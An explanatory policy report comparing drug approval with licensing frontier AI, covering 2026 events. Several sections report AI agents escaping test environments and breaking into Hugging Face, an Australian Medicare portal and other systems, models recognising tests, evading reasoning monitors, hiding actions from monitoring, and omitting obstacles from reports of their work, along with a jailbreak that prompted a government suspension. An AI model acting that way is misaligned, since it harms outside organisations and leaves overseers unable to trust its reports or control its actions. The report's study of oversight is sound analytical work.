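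In the most original part of the scheme, the developer would have to predict how well the model would perform at several points during training. If the model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and perhaps strengthen security. If the model matched the best existing models when training was a third complete, the board could order a pause. The developer would therefore have a reason to forecast honestly, since a low forecast would risk an interruption and a high one would require expensive precautions from the start.

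The weakest part of *Certified Safe* is its requirements for release, which it does not specify. It borrows the idea from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft against very precise rules. For example, a two-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of 1.2 percent at a certain point after take-off, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a crash landing. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific as the agency learns, but a board applying broad principles would have to rely heavily on its own judgment.

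*Certified Safe* cites American commercial aviation's two deaths since 2010 as evidence that the FAA's method works. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the flight control software involved. Regulators depend on companies for accurate information, as Frances Kelsey found when Merrell failed to tell her about thalidomide's nerve damage. As a precaution, the report sensibly proposes that the AI agency repeat a sample of the developer's experiments without revealing in advance which ones.

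### Why approval works for drugs

Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" only for systems in which the regulator's decision depends on tests it requires. Much existing AI regulation doesn't meet that definition. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess certain high-risk systems against standards, and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report some test results, but neither gave a regulator the power to block frontier models based on tests it required.

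The combination also influences companies over many years. A drug company usually earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, so even a very profitable firm needs the FDA's trust when it submits its next application. This incentive is not sufficient, since Merck had it and still withheld evidence of deaths in its Vioxx trials.

For approval to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product, measure its harms, observe its development and testing, and stop companies that bypass the process. Drugs meet these conditions fairly well, partly because doctors, hospitals, insurers and professional statisticians developed alongside the FDA. An insurer that refuses to pay for an unapproved drug, for example, helps the FDA enforce its approval requirement. All four conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI models.

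#### Identifying the product

A drug is the same molecule in every patient, so researchers can estimate its risks by combining data from thousands of people. An AI model, however, can change after the regulator has examined it. Its developer or a customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, and this can remove safeguards or add abilities. Someone can also make an approved model more dangerous without changing its weights, by building software around it that lets it use tools, plan a long task or try repeatedly until it succeeds.

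*Certified Safe* would require developers to announce safety changes and repeat a representative sample of tests while the model stays in use. This is meant to let developers correct faults without the delay of a new application for every change, while preventing a company from winning approval for one model and selling something quite different. The approach would work for small corrections, but the agency would have to know in advance which changes were small.

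The company that releases an AI product may also not have trained the model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these companies make decisions that affect the risk but often lack the expertise and information to test for it. The problem is worst when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone with suitable computers can then modify the model, and a regulator could approve the original without ever seeing a dangerous modified version.

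#### Measuring the harms

Drug regulators mostly know which injuries to look for, but there are no equally established measures of AI's most serious risks. Carpenter and Ezell warn that people tend to assume the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem, a term from the writer Nassim Taleb.

A developer can test a model in a million conversations for much less money than a drug company needs to recruit 30,000 patients. If none of the million produced a particular harmful answer, the true rate would probably be no more than about 3 per million. A model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still give up to 300 such answers daily at that rate. This estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure because people use models for almost anything and some try to misuse them.

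A capable model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Training can encourage this by rewarding models that behave well whenever they seem to be under test. A drug trial may have to hide from doctors and patients who is receiving the drug, but the drug itself cannot detect the trial. An AI regulator would have to prevent the model from recognising the test, and might not be able to tell whether this had worked.

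Carpenter and Ezell recommend combining evidence from a model's answers, its internal workings, and its behavior in a realistic but isolated computer environment. This could expose some models that perform well only when they are being tested. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, however, researchers had mostly studied the internal workings of small models, and it was unclear how much they could learn about large ones.

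#### Observing development and testing

A drug company must register an experimental drug with the FDA before trying it on people, and its trials involve hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians. An AI company can do almost everything in-house. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in May 2022. Those agencies also receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. AI developers published much less, and some of their internal tests may have left no proper record.

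The regulator therefore might know about a company but not all its tests, or might not know that a model existed. Very large training projects are easier to detect, because they need data centres whose owners can see unusual demand for computing power. *Certified Safe* relies on this to catch a developer that lies about the size of its model.

But size may become a poor guide to danger as developers learn to do more with less computing power. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). By late 2023, Mistral-7B had outperformed it with 7 billion. A fixed threshold could eventually burden harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones.

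A review just before release would also come too late to prevent theft of the model's weights or harm by a developer's own agents, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Requiring permission to train would address theft, because the developer would have to secure its data centre first. It would do less to prevent misuse inside the company, and *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use among the main ways a developer might evade the scheme.

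#### Stopping unapproved models

The FDA can seize drugs, fine companies and have border officials detain suspicious imports. An AI regulator could punish a domestic company that released a model without permission, but it could hardly keep out a model that a foreign developer had put on the internet. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that agreement between countries matters much more for AI than for drugs. A bad drug mostly harms patients in the country that approved it, whereas a dangerous model could be used against people anywhere.

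Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of measurable risks the greatest obstacles to AI approval, but they do not conclude that it is impossible. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to remove drugs from sale but not to approve them, and the present system took most of the following century to build. AI regulators could similarly begin with registration and reporting, learn what to measure, and later require approval.

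Drug history also shows the danger of that approach, because Congress passed the 1938 and 1962 laws only after the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters. A country can learn from disasters like these, but it might not recover from the worst ones that people fear from AI. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this risk may justify stricter rules from the start, even though regulators would have to write them with little experience.

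### The missing test of benefit

Most of these proposals would require a developer to prove that its model is safe enough, but not that it is useful. AI Now regards this as a basic mistake. Every AI system may do some harm, so a regulator has to decide whether the benefits justify that harm, which requires evidence of the benefits.

A regulator that judged AI only on safety would be in the FDA's position before the 1962 amendments, which required drug companies to prove effectiveness. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA reviews effectiveness but designs its own scheme around safety. Altman's proposed standards also concerned only dangerous abilities, though Marcus did mention benefit in his testimony.

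Leaving out benefits could make a regulator too strict or too lenient. Suppose two models are equally likely to help someone make a biological weapon, but one substantially speeds up vaccine research and the other mainly writes advertisements. A board that considered only safety would have to treat them alike. A drug regulator would also weigh their benefits, which is how thalidomide could be approved for leprosy and cancer after it had become unacceptable as a sleeping pill.

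Benefit is harder to test in AI than in medicine. A drug trial asks whether patients do better on an agreed measure, such as survival. The makers of general-purpose models often make few claims specific enough to check, and a system that works in a laboratory may fail in an office. The benefits may also go to someone other than the person at risk. AI Now gives the example of employers and banks, which choose AI systems and use them on applicants who may not know.

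Developers publish their models' scores on standard tests, but these are only surrogates for benefit, like the fall in a protein that helped thalidomide win accelerated approval for myeloma. Surrogates can be useful when researchers have shown that they predict the outcome that matters. Nobody has shown that higher mathematics scores predict earlier cures, so a regulator should give them little weight as evidence of medical benefit.

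AI Now's suggestion to test particular applications would solve part of the problem. A hospital could compare patients diagnosed with and without an AI system, much as it would test a drug. But a regulator could not decide from this comparison whether to allow the underlying model, because the model's total benefit depends on thousands of uses, many of which nobody has thought of yet.

### The executive order of June 2026

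President Donald Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other industry figures had called him, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI".

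Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave officials until 1 August to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

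Officials also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, who would use the model to strengthen the defences of essential services. The order states that this part does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

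The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but thinks it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release. This reading is fair because a later president or Congress could make the same tests compulsory. But the order currently lacks both parts of Carpenter and Ezell's definition, because developers do not have to take the tests and the government cannot use the results to refuse a release. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, and because they are classified, outside scientists cannot check their quality.

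A clause in the order prevents officials from using that part of the order as authority for a licensing system, but it does not take away powers they already have under other laws. The clause is therefore narrower than the explicit ban on an FDA-style approach that Tech Policy Press describes.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June the US government used one of those powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an export control directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the company's newest public model, and Mythos 5, a more capable model with more limited access. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

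According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way to get round the model's safeguards. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) says Amazon had reportedly given the government a report about a jailbreak, but RANE describes the method as giving access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said the model had found only a few minor, known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

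Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence. But neither side's public statements suggest that the company had hidden the risk. Anthropic said it had warned at launch that some jailbreaks existed and that people would probably find worse ones. The dispute was therefore about how to weigh the risks against the benefits, and in particular whether a model with imperfect safeguards should be on sale. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

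The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported. The more powerful model returned first, but only to selected users, much as thalidomide had returned under restricted distribution.

On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

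Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that licensing now existed in practice, but without published standards. The events largely support him. The government stopped Anthropic's Fable 5, allowed it back for approved users, and permitted its full release after Anthropic accepted conditions. The government had exercised a veto without publishing in advance the tests Fable 5 had to pass. Ten days earlier, the administration had ordered tests that gave it no power to block a release. Neither measure gives developers the main advantage of drug approval, which is knowing what evidence they must produce.

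The clearest contrast with medicine is in how officials explained their decisions. When American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, they announced the number of cases and doses the same day, so other scientists could judge whether the pause was an overreaction. By contrast, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Secrecy can be justified when publishing a method would help attackers, but the government could have given the details to independent experts or a court.

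The government may still have been right to act. If a jailbreak really had made Mythos-level abilities available to hostile states, waiting for a full hearing could have been reckless. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided Congress creates a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could allow an emergency suspension for a few days and require officials to justify any extension.

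The affair did not persuade the White House to create a formal regulator. In July one of its advisers spoke against an "FDA for AI". Geoffrey Hinton called for one in October.

### Delay, incumbents and foreign rivals

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, called licensing a "recipe for technological stagnation", in a passage AI Now quotes. The FDA usually takes 6 to 10 months to review a drug after years of trials. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. If a model leads the field for a year, a ten-month review would take most of that time, while a 30-day review would take about a twelfth. Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments is a reminder that delay also harms patients when the missing products would have helped them.

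*Certified Safe* replies that the agency and the developer could plan the final tests during the months of training and review results as they arrived. This would probably avoid much of the delay for a developer whose model behaved as expected. The remaining delay could be very valuable if the tests found a serious fault, but poor tests would delay the benefits without making anyone safer.

Licensing could also protect the companies that already dominate the market. Large companies such as Microsoft, which lobbied for licensing, can afford lawyers and safety teams that a new rival cannot. AI Now, which generally favours stronger regulation, calls the FDA "a clear example" of how such hurdles reduce competition. It also warns that the companies the FDA reviews have influence over the agency, because it depends on their fees and regularly submits its budget to them.

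The threshold partly addresses this objection. The most capable models of 2024 already cost more than $100 million to train, so the scheme would exempt most small companies, and the government could subsidise compliance for the rest. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work best in an industry with only a few large companies, because a regulator can watch them all. If so, a government may have to choose between more competition and more effective licensing.

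The hardest objection to answer is that a strict American licensing system might slow American companies while developers elsewhere released similar models, or might encourage laboratories to move abroad. The United States would then bear the burden of regulation and still face the danger.

Carpenter and Ezell offer some evidence against this fear. European countries long had weaker drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it, and many observers now consider Europe stricter. Governments have copied AI institutions too, with Japan, Canada and the United States creating AI safety institutes after Britain did.

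The drug example is only partly reassuring. A European drug company had to satisfy the FDA to reach American patients, and a foreign AI company that sells access to its model would face similar pressure, but one that gives away the weights would not. Licensing could do more about rivals who would otherwise steal an American model. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that AI companies' security was inadequate against the most capable governments. A rule requiring developers to have security in place before training a model might slow them slightly, but it could also stop a rival from stealing the result.

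## Restricted releases, pauses and disclosure by AI developers in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their most dangerous models and when to stop training them, except when the government briefly intervened against Fable 5. Both adopted gated access, releasing a model or capability only to vetted users. They also paused some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and later published long accounts of what went wrong.

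### Who gets access and who decides

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of about 50 organisations that included Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, so that defenders could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that Amazon's cloud customers had to be on an allow-list, which favoured companies critical to the internet and people who maintain widely used open-source software. Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according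 to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

By November, Anthropic was offering one model under two names, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes. Claude Fable 5.2, the version for ordinary customers, has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the version for vetted security teams and life scientists. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, so the safeguards made almost no difference to performance on that test.

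OpenAI restricted a capability instead of a whole model. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of its two danger levels. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release the model generally but give its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. Other defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to TestingCatalog, an earlier OpenAI scheme had grown to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and tied higher levels of access to authentication.

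| | Thalidomide in the United States | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Registered patients of registered doctors | Vetted security teams and life scientists | A few testers, then defenders in Daybreak Blue |
| What they must show | Signed consent and, for women who could become pregnant, negative tests | Whatever Anthropic's verification programmes require | Whatever OpenAI requires |
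| What the supplier monitors | Pregnancies and survey answers | Prompts and responses, with 30 days' storage by default | The model's reasoning and actions, with automatic stops |
| Who sets the conditions | The FDA and the manufacturer | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. These leaders also have to sell the product, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Celgene had the same conflict of interest over thalidomide, but the FDA could withdraw the drug if the restrictions failed.

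The developers are also vaguer about who qualifies for access. The thalidomide programme set out exactly which tests a woman needed and when. Anthropic's product page for Mythos 5.2 does not list what an applicant must prove, and *Path to Astra* does not explain how OpenAI chose its testers. Outsiders who know only that a company vetted someone cannot judge how well it did so.

### How far the thalidomide comparison holds

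The comparison with drugs holds best for control of supply. Customers send requests to a model on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can monitor the requests and end access at once. A pharmacist who dispensed 28 capsules could not see who swallowed them, and the same lack of oversight let Brazilian patients' tablets reach their relatives. But until Anthropic finishes a new monitoring system, some customers with advanced cyber access may keep an arrangement under which it stores none of their data, leaving it less to examine if it later suspects misuse.

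Cyber abilities are also easier to measure than most of AI's dangers. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of whether it could exploit known software flaws, and in a follow-up test on 20 newer flaws it discovered and used two that nobody had reported. These results gave OpenAI good evidence of what the model could do before releasing it. However, while the FDA could recognise a failure of the thalidomide programme from a pregnancy or an affected birth, the victim of a cyberattack may notice nothing. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not detected it.

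Screening users of a restricted AI model is much harder than screening thalidomide patients. A pregnancy test detects the condition that makes thalidomide so dangerous, and a woman taking the drug normally wants to avoid harming a fetus as much as the manufacturer does. An identity check can confirm who a security researcher is but not what they intend, and an attacker has reason to lie. Monitoring their work may not reveal their intent either, since defenders and attackers both begin by looking for flaws.

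Public customers also receive a model that has the dangerous abilities, with safeguards meant to block their use, whereas a pharmacy gives an unregistered customer no thalidomide. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). OpenAI adds other filters and is stricter with suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower. But the number of people who can try is growing. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that on 27 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that it also rated Critical, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users.

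Copying weakens the controls further. An approved user can share a working attack as easily as any other text, and anyone who stole the model's weights would avoid the vetting and monitoring. Anthropic considered Mythos valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Restricting one model also achieves less as its successors improve. With its safeguards off, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7 percent for the restricted Mythos 5.1.

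The comparison with thalidomide fails most seriously for victims who are not users. A fetus doesn't choose to be exposed to thalidomide, but the drug's programme could protect it through its mother. The organisations that AI agents broke into had no such connection to the people running the tests. Vetting customers could not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened while developers and their partners were training or testing models.

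A closer drug precedent is Merrell's distribution of experimental thalidomide before the 1962 law gave the FDA control over human trials. No American regulator has similar control over how AI companies test unreleased models.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case.

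A longer pause followed, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September.

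OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's work under the new safeguards uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself. Staff are supposed to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

But OpenAI wrote the conditions for ending the pause and judged when it had met them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees developers will take that time.

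On 20 September, after the restart, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so customers had apparently kept their access to released models. Safety testing also continued. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and some escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet.

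OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and barred training runs from accessing the internet. The pause improved security because the tests exposed real ways out. It also showed that the standards OpenAI had accepted in August were too low. OpenAI stressed that agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

Outsiders could check only part of this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its working systems, but that they had not verified the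 repairs.

### Anthropic's halt to outside cyber tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to examine its own tests, and on 30 July it reported the three break-ins. Outside evaluators had been running Claude models without the usual cyber safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection but did. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

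Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, while other training continued. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside and internal evaluations and most of the suspended training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review. Outside testers now had to isolate the model, state exactly what it was allowed to attack and monitor it in real time. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR.

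The halt stopped some of the outside testing that could reveal whether a new model was dangerous. When regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, doctors kept reporting clots in people who had already received it, whereas Anthropic could learn less about a model's cyber abilities while nobody was testing them. A short halt was still reasonable because the tests were putting other organisations at risk.

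### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it told users about its work. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and still released GPT-6.1 Terra a month later.

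GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI confirmed the decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

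The first of these faults resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have improved on GPT-6.1, since these comparisons are with GPT-6. But OpenAI had never stated in advance how honest a model's reports must be before release, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI had relaxed it.

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, evaluated the original GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on their findings. On 16 November, the day before GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other groups to assess its work from inside the company. Apollo's six-person team is to spend four months there. Its reports will come too late to have influenced the release of GPT-6.2, but they could affect later decisions.

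By late November OpenAI had ended its broad training pauses, Anthropic had resumed its outside cyber evaluations, and GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a new requirement for "safety cases" and a review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that neither company had announced a general halt. Anthropic had delayed one stage of training to strengthen safety. Employees of both companies said that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Anthropic cautioned that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk, as the summer's incidents had already shown.

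### Have the developers concealed the risks?

On the public evidence, the developers have a much better record of disclosure than Merck, whose most damaging Vioxx documents came out through lawsuits. OpenAI published unfavourable results about a model it was about to sell. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of misconduct as severe as the break-ins. It also told two organisations about intrusions they had not noticed and might never have discovered.

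OpenAI was slower to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks. By comparison, Celgene had 24 hours to tell the FDA about a pregnancy during thalidomide treatment. A company may need time to establish what happened, but a first warning can be brief, and the owner of an affected system needs it to look for damage. OpenAI later apologised for its response to breaches of Australian government systems (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*).

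No public evidence shows that OpenAI meant to hide the Medicare incident permanently. By late October, its review of past activity had led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But late disclosure can do some of the same harm as concealment, because the victim can't protect itself in the meantime.

A company can also be unaware of a danger because it did not look for it. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of the records from its riskiest tests, and only after the tests had finished. It was not hiding break-ins it had not found, but Massengill could have made the same defense about the solvent it had not tested. Anthropic had less reason than Massengill to think an ordinary check was missing, because its partners were supposed to have isolated the tests. However, it was deliberately running models without their cyber safeguards.

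The companies still choose much of what outsiders see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to explain how the omissions affect its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The favourable view of the developers' candour is provisional because few of their internal documents are public.

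### Why disclosure does not settle the balance

A warning can shift some responsibility to a person who is free to act on it. A patient who understands the danger of Vioxx can refuse it, and a security firm can decline to use Mythos. But Hugging Face and the Australian government never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests, so even full public disclosure would not have given OpenAI permission to expose them to the risks. Similarly, announcing that thalidomide causes birth defects would not excuse a company for putting it in the water supply.

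Going ahead despite a grave danger can be worse when a firm knows about it. A firm that has published evidence of the danger can no longer claim that it was unaware, so it needs a stronger reason to go ahead.

The developers' best argument is that these models help defenders find flaws before attackers do. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market in June, dozens of prominent security leaders warned that the action could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They may be right. OpenAI reported the two flaws Astra had discovered to the software's maintainers, which is a small example of the benefit. But the companies' candour does not show whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Showing that would require comparing the attacks the models help defenders prevent with those they cause or make easier.

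OpenAI's rules for release do not require that comparison. The test is whether safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI, unlike a drug company, makes the final decision itself.

Judging honest companies harshly might lead them to disclose less in future. Disclosure has been valuable, since Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI had reported one. A regulator could therefore reduce the penalty for companies that report incidents promptly and increase it for those that hide them, while still forbidding both to continue tests that put other people at unacceptable risk.

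## Who pays for AI harm: liability, immunity and no-fault funds

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the United States had no special law on who should pay for the damage. People harmed by AI generally have to rely on the same negligence and product liability rules as anyone else, and courts are still working out how those rules apply to software. The Governor of California (2025) announced a law that stops companies that develop, alter or use AI from avoiding liability by claiming that the technology acted on its own.

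In response to vaccine injuries, American courts held Cutter strictly liable, and legislators created a no-fault fund in 1986 and granted immunity for emergency products in 2005. Each approach has a counterpart among the proposals for AI, but none of those proposals was federal law by late November 2026.

### Charging for near misses

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour has to pay, however carefully he kept the animal. The law applies this strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done with care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses the tiger to argue that frontier AI development belongs in this category. Because his rule would cover development itself, developers could be liable for harm from a model that escapes during a test as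 well as from one on sale.

Strict liability does little to deter a firm that could never pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of harm, nearly as much as the world produces in a year. It imposes an expected loss of $1 trillion on other people (0.01 × $100 trillion). But it can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion (0.01 × $1 trillion). If taking the risk brought in an extra $50 billion, the firm would gain $40 billion on average. Even the $10 billion figure overstates what liability could take from the firm, because it would no longer be worth $1 trillion after causing a catastrophe.

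A larger firm would still bear only a small share of the expected harm. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited a valuation near $2 trillion for Anthropic's stock market offering. A firm of that size would bear 2 percent of the expected harm instead of 1 percent.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making the firm pay before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation for the victim's actual loss. Suppose an AI agent tries to shut down a power grid but only disables one hospital's computers, causing a $20 million loss. The developer would pay for the hospital's loss, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked.

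In a simple version, the court would set the charge for a near miss by dividing the expected catastrophic harm by the chance of a near miss. A 1 in 10,000 risk of the $100 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the same conduct had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, the charge would be $100 billion. The firm's expected bill would then be $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. If the firm were liable only for the catastrophe itself, its expected loss would be $100 million.

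The method fails for the largest risks. With a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the charge after the same near miss would have to be $10 trillion, ten times what the firm is worth. Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities, as described in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. The insurance would make developers pay something before any accident and give insurers a reason to inspect them, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion charge.

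Weil has acknowledged other limits. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, he wrote that liability struggles with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his term for smaller accidents of the same kind. It also cannot hold a developer responsible when its progress pushes rivals to hurry and take less care. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he accepted that firms might learn to eliminate the warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a developer could block the trick an agent had used without changing the agent's tendency to break rules. Weil proposes charging firms most for accidents they could prevent only by also reducing the catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would need to know how closely the accident and the catastrophic risk are connected, which AI researchers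 don't know.

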